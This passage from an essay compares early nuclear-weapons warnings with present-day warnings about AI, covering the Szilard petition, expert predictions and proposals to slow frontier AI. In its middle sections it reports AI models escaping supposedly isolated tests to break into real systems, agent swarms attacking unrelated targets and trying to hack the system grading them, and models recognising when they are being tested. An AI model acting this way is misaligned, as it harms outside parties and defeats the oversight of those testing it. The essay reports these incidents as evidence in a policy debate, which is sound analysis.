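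In June a committee of Chicago scientists, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent a report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to CERN Courier's summary of the Chicago view, they argued that the basic ideas could not stay secret and that other countries would be able to make bombs. They therefore thought that if the United States attacked Japan by surprise, it would lose the trust it needed for an agreement to control such weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a note in which he objected that the report did not consider the lives a quick end to the war might save.

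A few days later Stimson's scientific panel (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer) advised that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The panel added that its members had no special competence in political or military questions. Szilard never learned whether Stimson had read Franck's report.

Szilard thought the government would now decide on grounds of expediency, so he wrote a petition on moral grounds. Fifty-nine scientists signed the version of 3 July, which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war because the nation that set the precedent might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The chemists he approached would not sign because they thought the only question was which course would save more lives. A milder version of 17 July got 70 signatures. It asked Truman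 not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the Allies had published in detail, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. The Allies published terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. But the terms mentioned neither the bomb nor the emperor's future, so it is doubtful that they were as detailed as the petition required.

Franck and others would sign only if the petition went through official channels. Compton passed it to the army on 24 July, together with a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. He reported that they strongly favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, though only 46% had chosen that option. Groves held the papers until 1 August, then sent them to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad, and Stimson's officials decided that forwarding the papers would serve no useful purpose. The United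 States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Szilard and the younger scientists were right about how soon the Soviet Union could make a bomb, a question that bore on all these decisions. They said after the war that it would need no more than five years. Bush, Compton and James Conant estimated about fifteen, and Byrnes heard estimates of seven to fifteen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

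### Grace's study of whether it helped

In 2015 Katja Grace examined whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, summarised her 72-page study in *New report*. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews, including the one with Wellerstein. The institute cautions that nobody had separately checked her conclusions.

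Grace credits Szilard with several important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He was right about the scale, since the Hiroshima bomb was equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the largest conventional bombs of the war held a few tons of explosive. She finds that Szilard's patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. She agrees with Wellerstein that the Einstein letter led to Briggs's committee, and that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

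She judges the withholding campaign more favourably. It kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to withhold theirs, and she thinks it probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. It may have made little difference in fact, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. The carbon measurement is the best evidence for her view, since publishing it would have corrected a mistake that German physicists later made. But even with a reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb, which required an industrial effort it never attempted.

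Wellerstein also considers the campaign Szilard's most important contribution, though partly for a result that Szilard did not intend. Control over the secrecy that physicists had voluntarily adopted in 1940 passed first to civilian officials and then, by 1943, to the army. Most of those who set it up expected it to be temporary. In August 1945 Szilard tried to publish his petition, and Groves had it stamped "Secret". An army officer told Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project.

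## How AI researchers' warnings compare with the early ones

The physicists who tried to influence the use of the bomb in 1945 feared what governments would do with it, while the first people to warn about computers, a few years later, feared what the machines themselves might do. AI researchers who give the latter warning today have more evidence than Soddy had, because they can observe the technology at work, but they disagree more about the harm it could cause. They also ask for more specific measures, and many of them work for the companies that would have to comply.

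### Turing, Wiener and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the computer in the 1930s, compared human minds to atomic piles in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that most minds are like a pile below its critical size, because an idea that enters one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are above that size, and he asked whether a machine could be too. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk that May, he said the danger would almost certainly arrive within the next thousand years, if it came at all.

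In 1947 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicly refused to send one of his papers to a missile engineer, citing the experience of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) explained how a machine could do harm that nobody intended. A machine pursues exactly the goal people give it, and it may work too fast for them to step in before it finishes. Wiener therefore warned that people had better be sure the goal is what they really want. His evidence was modest, mainly a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

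I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German ciphers with Turing, took the argument further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first machine to surpass people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it would probably be built before 2000, and that human survival depended on building it early.

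### The warnings of 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI. He had thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. At the end of May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the statement, but it did not commit them to any specific action.

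In October 2025, a more definite statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton signed this too, but the three company heads were not among the first signatories.

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates compared AI with nuclear weapons. They met on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, at a conference organised partly by Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement that Joseph Rotblat helped to found after he left Los Alamos. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that representatives of the AI industry and AI workers also took part. More than a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration in Rome on 16 July (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026). They wrote in *Humanity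 at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, that "We failed", and that AI presents a similar danger.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about three years there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who could see the danger kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want them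 to), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law to bring this about and described what Anthropic had begun to do without one.

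### A known store and an unknown outcome

Soddy could predict what a sudden release of atomic energy would do, but not how anyone would bring it about. Today's researchers can point to alarming abilities in AI systems that companies have already built, but nobody can calculate what will happen if those abilities keep growing.

Some of the evidence comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the models got around the controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that attacked targets unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the system that graded them. Anthropic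 found four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests.

The damage at Hugging Face was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that abilities will keep rising and the faults will remain. Unlike Soddy, Amodei gave a period short enough to check. But he wrote only that a swarm could be capable of this, so a year without such an attack would not quite prove him wrong.

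The argument that AI could cause extinction requires a longer chain of reasoning. AI would have to surpass people in nearly everything that matters for power, pursue aims its makers did not want, and do so in a way nobody could stop in time. The break-ins are mild evidence that systems sometimes do what nobody asked for, but not that people would be unable to stop a much more capable one. A researcher can therefore accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion, while a physicist who accepted the measurements of 1903 could argue only about whether anyone would ever release the energy.

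Good's intelligence explosion is the part of the forecast that most resembles a chain reaction. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because companies use it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress will keep accelerating if each improvement makes the following ones easier by enough, but it will slow down if improvements become harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them. The neutron count of 1939 did much to settle the equivalent question for uranium. AI forecasters have no comparable measurement and rely on models whose results vary widely.

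### Machines that act against their makers' wishes

Most of the early atomic warnings were about misuse, and a few were about accidentally igniting the planet. AI researchers warn of both misuse and accidents. Amodei fears cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and the laureates in Rome asked for a treaty against what they called the "reckless integration" of AI into the control of nuclear weapons. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) treats the treaty as their main demand.

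Coxon and Hubinger mainly fear losing control of AI, a danger that had no counterpart in physics. Uranium has no aims, so nobody in the 1930s had to consider whether it would work against the people who handled it. This fear is closest to an accident warning, since nobody would intend the disaster, but it is harder to check. Bethe could dismiss the burning of the atmosphere because theory reliably predicted how nitrogen would behave. AI researchers have no such theory of what a trained system will do in new circumstances, and their tests have become less reliable. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models "know when they're being tested". Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere if the system can recognise the test.

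Even after an incident, people may disagree about what kind of danger it revealed. Anthropic staff mistakenly left some of the company's tests connected to the internet, and in July Anthropic attributed the break-ins by its models mainly to operational failures. After finding a fourth break-in in September, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations are probably right, since the staff's mistake gave the models internet access and the models used it to break in.

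### How soon, and how many experts agree

AI researchers' warnings give much closer dates than the early scientists' did. Turing spoke of a thousand years and Vernadsky of a few years or a century. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

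Researchers who speak out are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so surveys are a better guide to the field's views. In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). A researcher might favour this because of job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction.

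The usual source for probabilities is still a survey of 2,778 researchers from the autumn of 2023, in which 1,321 people estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The researchers were divided. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean to 16.2%. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began.

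*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk, so their answers are hardly an independent opinion.

Researchers' dates are even less stable than their probabilities. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median moved by more than 69 years when the question was instead about automating all human labour. The two questions describe almost the same event, so the researchers cannot have had a settled view of when it would happen. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, and the same people may now answer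 differently.

Nobody polled physicists about the atomic bomb in 1939. Surveys of AI researchers, despite their faults, show that serious concern is common in the field and that most researchers in 2023 did not consider human extinction likely.

### Professors then, employees now

Soddy, Rutherford, Eddington and Aston all had university posts, and none stood to make money from atomic energy. Szilard held patents, which made British physicists suspicious of him. Today many of the most prominent warnings come from people whose income depends on AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

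Amodei's position is the most awkward, because his company sells the technology he warns about. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that his November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In September, Karpf (2026) had objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and that the industry should not be trusted to police itself. A warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises its power, and safety rules can be harder on small competitors than on the leader. But Amodei asked for rules that would let the government block his own company's models, which suggests that he wants more than to sell them. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, but believes that a leading company can draw its rivals towards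 safer practices.

Coxon gave up more to speak. He left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but little evidence that he was right. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. If that is true, the most worried employees are those who know the most and also own the most shares, so it is hard to tell from their position alone how far to trust them.

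A clear advantage for the public of having researchers work at AI companies is that they can see evidence outsiders can't. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies, and outsiders learned of several incidents only because a company disclosed them or an employee left. Rutherford and Soddy, by contrast, published their measurements, and any competent physicist could repeat them.

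### From moral progress to waiting periods

Rutherford hoped that people would be living at peace before anyone released atomic energy, and Soddy wanted to reform money. Neither could have told officials what specific steps to take. The recent requests are much easier to turn into rules. The laureates in Rome asked that no organisation begin fully automated self-improvement unless it can monitor the process and stop it. They also want developers to be liable for what their models do and governments to arrange a slowdown that each side can verify.

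Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and powers to control the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

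He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would carry on and the world would lose great benefits. William Bragg gave much the same two reasons when he answered the Bishop of Ripon in 1928. A pause would have been harder to enforce in Bragg's day, when nuclear experiments needed little equipment. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count if the country let them in. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a pause by the United States alone would use up its lead within a year.

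Amodei also explains better than the early scientists did what a delay would be for. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes another year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

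Anthropic has begun to slow some of its work on its own. It delayed pretraining for its next system from November to January to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. The company has also paused some launches, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

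Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. If the company kept up the 14-day wait, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait for everyone would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the reasoning behind the two-to-three-day estimate is sound.

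Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If a year or two is enough, American companies might gain most of that time by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Lifland expects it to take many years, which would be longer than any American lead, so a treaty would be necessary.

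### The reaction in September 2026

The British government ignored Soddy's 1915 address, but Coxon's post warning about AI had more than 150 million views within days. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, American senators with very different politics, both took up the issue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll that month found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

Coxon's warning was not obviously better than earlier ones. Jan Leike wrote something very similar when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had turned against AI in the meantime, largely because of the data centres going up near people's homes. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it. True beliefs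 spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop" and a fear of change. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could deal with any harm, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Robert Millikan was just as dismissive of Soddy in 1928, but he gave a physical argument that other physicists could check. Michael commented on the worried people's mood but did not explain why they were wrong about the technology. He also had an interest in the matter, since he was in charge of bringing AI into the armed forces and had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on its use.

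Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits made a more useful objection. He told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security was a more attainable place to start than alignment. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. Hall explains that existing defences were built against human attackers, who have to sleep, and Aggarwal expects 10,000 AI agents working together to find a way in eventually. Dinaburg's advice is sensible whether or not Coxon is right about extinction. It would become inadequate only if AI systems became able to defeat any security people could devise, which is what Coxon predicts.

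Others had heard similar warnings before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions that it will happen soon, but it is little evidence against a claim that the risk is one in ten over a decade.

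### Withholding in 1939 and in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Such cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without a secret key. A weakness is a way to solve such a problem with much less work than its designers expected. The companies had promptly told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and restricted access to the findings. They did not identify the affected systems and are not publishing their methods.

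The news came out in a disorderly way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some newer encryption standards on Monday. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it turned out to be a separate matter. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, and the same day the government denied that there was any immediate and widespread threat. The price of Bitcoin plunged. By Saturday, when the companies made their joint statement, an American official felt the need to say that nobody had to hoard food.

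This closely resembles Szilard's campaign for silence about uranium. In both cases, rival groups made the same discovery at nearly the same time, which suggested that others would soon follow. Part of the news was public, but the useful details were not. The missing detail was the number of neutrons per fission in 1939 and the location of the weaknesses in 2026. Even knowing that the weaknesses exist helps a rival, who can search for them with confidence that they are there.

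The greatest difference is that the companies are waiting for a fix to be put in place. Encryption standards based on different mathematics already exist, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. Each month of secrecy gives banks, governments and businesses more time to switch to these standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The physicists had no comparable fix, so their silence could only slow Germany down. Even after everyone has switched, however, a spy who has stored old encrypted messages may still be able to read them.

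The companies also needed far fewer people to agree. Szilard's plan had depended on rivals in four countries, while Anthropic and OpenAI were in one country and already talking to the same government. Their task was much easier, more like Gregory Breit's in 1940. They gave up less than Joliot-Curie, who risked losing the credit for his discovery if he kept quiet. The companies announced theirs together and kept the exact dates private, so neither could claim to have been first. Cryptographers were also used to warning those who can fix a flaw before describing it in public, a custom nuclear physicists did not have in 1939.

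Telling a government about a danger carries the risk that it will exploit the information, as Einstein and Szilard found. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and knowing about a weakness in widely used cryptography helps it do both. In their statement, the companies do not mention any limit on how the government may use the findings.

Szilard's plan left every laboratory free to repeat the measurement with its own radium and beryllium. Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to restrict the equipment, by adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they can do this only with their own models, and they acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States do such research too. Their secret will last until somebody else's model finds the same mathematics, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether that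 will happen before the new standards are in place.

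## Whether the nuclear history shows whom to believe about AI

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies can check what the companies report about their models, and nobody can yet test a superintelligence. Most people therefore have to decide whose opinion to trust, and the experts disagree. Several writers have looked for guidance in Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", less than twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

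### The argument from mistaken experts

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of the world's most eminent physicists told the public not to expect useful energy from the atom.
2. They were wrong. Physicists ran a reactor in 1942, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945.
3. Some of the most eminent AI researchers now dismiss the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe.
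4. The two situations are alike, so the AI researchers' dismissal deserves little weight.

Even if dismissals of the danger from AI are unreliable, that does not show that AI is dangerous.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) tell the story near the start of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes treating AI as a matter of national security. They write that Szilard sketched the idea of a chain reaction the day after Rutherford's speech, and that AI is now "at a similar stage". They add that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, fear what they helped to create.

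The evidence for the next-day date is thin, and the comparison between the stages of the two technologies is doubtful too. In 1933 physicists disagreed about whether usable atomic energy was possible at all, because nobody knew of a reaction that would work. By 2025 companies were already selling AI, and much of the disagreement was about whether people could control more capable versions of it. Rutherford's mistake is a reason to distrust experts who say that AI will never do some task, but it is much weaker evidence against experts who expect AI to become very capable and think people will keep control of it.

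*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), retells how Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. It concludes that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. It explicitly rejects the idea that every remote possibility is worth worrying about if it might kill us.

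Fermi is an awkward example, because he had already raised the possibility of a chain reaction, and "Nuts!" may have been his answer to the request for secrecy. A single event also cannot show that his 10% estimate was wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. If Szilard would have said 50%, the outcome favours his judgement over Fermi's by five to one, which is too little evidence to support a rule about experts.

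Some of Fermi's defenders suggest that he had reason for doubt, since the Earth had never blown up in a natural chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* replies that people can always find plausible arguments against true claims. People can also find plausible arguments for false alarms.

A 2025 essay in UnHerd makes a more modest case. Its author imagines an educated person in the early 1930s who knows that Soddy believes in atomic energy and Rutherford does not, and who cannot overrule either. In the author's view, this person should have been very uncertain, and uncertainty about whether a new technology can destroy cities is a good reason to be scared. The author thinks the public is in the same position today, because Hinton and Bengio disagree with their fellow pioneer Yann LeCun, who calls the idea of extinction "preposterously ridiculous". The author expects AI to turn out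 mostly well, but thinks anyone who is sure of it is overconfident.

This argument requires only that expert disagreement should leave other people unsure, not that expert dismissals are worthless. But it doesn't establish how unsure they should be. When two eminent people disagree, the chance of disaster could still be one in two or one in a thousand, and those call for very different precautions. Soddy and Rutherford also contradicted each other less than the essay suggests. Soddy said that atoms hold a great deal of energy. Rutherford agreed, but said that bombarding them with charged particles was a hopeless way to get it out, so someone who understood exactly what each man was claiming could have believed them both.

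### The warnings that nobody repeats

People quote Rutherford's "moonshine" speech because the discovery of fission followed it. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, few people would remember the speech. In the same period, there were also warnings that a nuclear reaction could ignite the planet, and the physicists who dismissed them were right.

The "death rays" of the 1920s did not come true either. In 1924 the English inventor Harry Grindell Matthews told newspapers that he had an invisible ray that could stop engines and explode gunpowder. The Air Ministry offered him £1,000 if he could stop a motorcycle engine under conditions it set, and he declined. In 1935 the ministry asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether such a ray was possible. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that heating a man's blood enough to give him a high fever from five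 kilometres away would take a hopelessly large amount of power. Doing it in ten minutes with a transmitter that radiates in all directions would take some 50 gigawatts, the output of about fifty large power stations. The two men suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead, which led to British radar.

How much an expert's dismissal should count against an idea depends on how often experts dismiss false ideas and how often they dismiss true ones. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right before we know what experts think of it, and experts dismiss 90% of false ideas. If they dismiss only 10% of true ideas, their dismissal lowers the chance to about 1.2%. If they dismiss 50% of true ideas, it lowers the chance only to about 5.8%. Atomic energy is one example of a true idea that many experts dismissed, and one example is far too few to estimate either rate.

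Ord writes that the history of technology is "littered with examples" of ideas that prominent scientists ridiculed shortly before they came true. He concludes that such ridicule is weaker evidence than people think, though he adds that not everything in science fiction will be built. A long enough list of examples would show that experts dismiss true ideas fairly often, but not how many of the ideas they ridiculed deserved it, because people collect those cases less eagerly.

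AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, looked for past cases that resemble today's efforts to make AI safe. Under the criteria in its *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the danger had to be new and hard to predict, and leading scientists had to be largely unconcerned. People had to have begun acting at least fifteen years before they expected the danger, with a remedy that was useful for little else and little chance to learn from feedback. The search produced four reasonable candidates, but all four concern the atomic bomb, so they count as one case for the purpose of judging experts. Three are efforts by Szilard, and the fourth is Wells's novel, which may not have been an attempt to reduce the danger.

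Ord calls the making of the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because five major powers attempted it during the war. Comparing their programmes can show why some did better than others. But all five started from the same discovery and faced the same physics, so they are not five separate tests of whether to believe physicists.

The popular story also leaves out some experts. It usually features Szilard, who had no secure post and was right. Matias (2026) reviews *Strange Stability*, the historian Benjamin Wilson's book about the arms-control experts of the Cold War. In Wilson's account, they gained money and power by advising the government and arguing for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. Matias sees many parallels with AI policy in 2026. An expert with a financial interest may still be right, but a history that ends in 1945 makes people who give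 warnings look more independent than they often are.

### What a failed method can rule out

Rutherford and Bethe gave two of the most famous reassurances about nuclear energy. Rutherford was wrong, while Bethe was right that a bomb would not ignite the air. Both were leading authorities, so eminence does not explain the difference. The case against ignition in the 1946 report LA-602 covered every temperature, while Rutherford's figures covered only charged particles.

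A result about known methods does not rule out other methods. This part of the argument from mistaken experts holds regardless of how many cases anyone has counted. It does not apply where a physical law rules out every method, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines. No law of physics forbade the release of atomic energy in 1933, and radium was already releasing it. Similarly, no known law prevents a machine from becoming more capable than people, but none implies that people would lose control of it.

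In *Don’t Worry*, Sandberg gives three conditions for deciding when evidence of safety holds outside the circumstances in which someone obtained it:

1. Nobody can change the circumstances.
2. The result extends smoothly to new circumstances.
3. The thing that has proved impossible is something the danger depends on.

He presents these as alternatives, but the third is always necessary, along with at least one of the other two. LA-602 met the second and third, since a hotter bomb was possible but the calculation already covered it. The French experiment that reassured *Scientific American* in 1940 met neither of the first two.

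Sandberg applies the conditions to claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or do serious harm. Such claims fail the first condition because developers can change the circumstances by training a new model or giving it better tools. The claim that AI models will always make things up might be true, but it fails the third condition because people also make things up, and some people are dangerous anyway.

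The first two conditions apply equally to evidence of danger. In 2026, AI models broke into real systems during badly isolated tests. This does not mean that a future model will defeat every defence, because security engineers can change the circumstances too.

Experts may also mean different things when they call an estimate conservative. Ord recalls that at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, the developers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while the safety researchers thought it conservative to assume that it would be faster. Szilard and Fermi had disagreed in the same way in 1939. It therefore helps to ask which mistake an expert who uses the word is trying to avoid.

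### What researchers have taken from the bomb

The nuclear analogy, which draws conclusions about AI from the history of nuclear science and weapons, has uses other than choosing between experts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to recommend policies for AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two indexes of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She sorted the works into four problem areas.

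| Problem area | Nuclear history | Examples of what researchers take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Fission research and the first plans for international control | Secrets leak, and radical proposals may briefly get a hearing |
| Rivalry between states | The arms race and deterrence | Threats of sabotage might deter a bid for dominance |
| International agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms treaties | Inspectors may be able to count chips more easily than they can examine software |
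| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. An essay arguing only that the comparison is useless would probably not have qualified, so the 43 works lean towards people who found it useful. She discusses several popular critics separately. She also noticed that the earlier works mostly studied the 1940s, while recent ones more often study later treaties and regulation. She suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history shifts before researchers finish studying it.

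Ord, whose report is among the 43, documents how badly wartime secrecy worked against spies. By one Soviet estimate, Soviet agents collected about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, and historians often credit these pages with saving the Soviet Union one or two years. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the bomb at about the time American scientists first saw its findings. Ord infers that even if an AI project were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be too close behind for developers to plan on building powerful AI first and learning to control it just before they finish.

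But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until four years after the United States. Its spies could steal designs, but it still had to obtain uranium and build factories. A thief who copies a trained AI model gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Ord's warning may therefore apply even more strongly to stolen models than to leaked ideas.

Secrecy sometimes revealed what it was meant to hide. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project, to set out what scientists could discuss. The first version had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor, but censors cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the cut that the subject mattered.

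At other times openness gave away less than physicists feared. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. If they missed that paper, they might also have missed one by Fermi. This weakens the case, supported by Grace's study of Szilard, that Fermi's silence about graphite held the German project back.

Knowing too little about a rival can also be dangerous. In 1943 Germany had no working reactor, but some American physicists feared that it had been running one for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. They began theoretical work on such poisons themselves, choosing substances that the body readily absorbs, and stopped once they judged a German attack unlikely.

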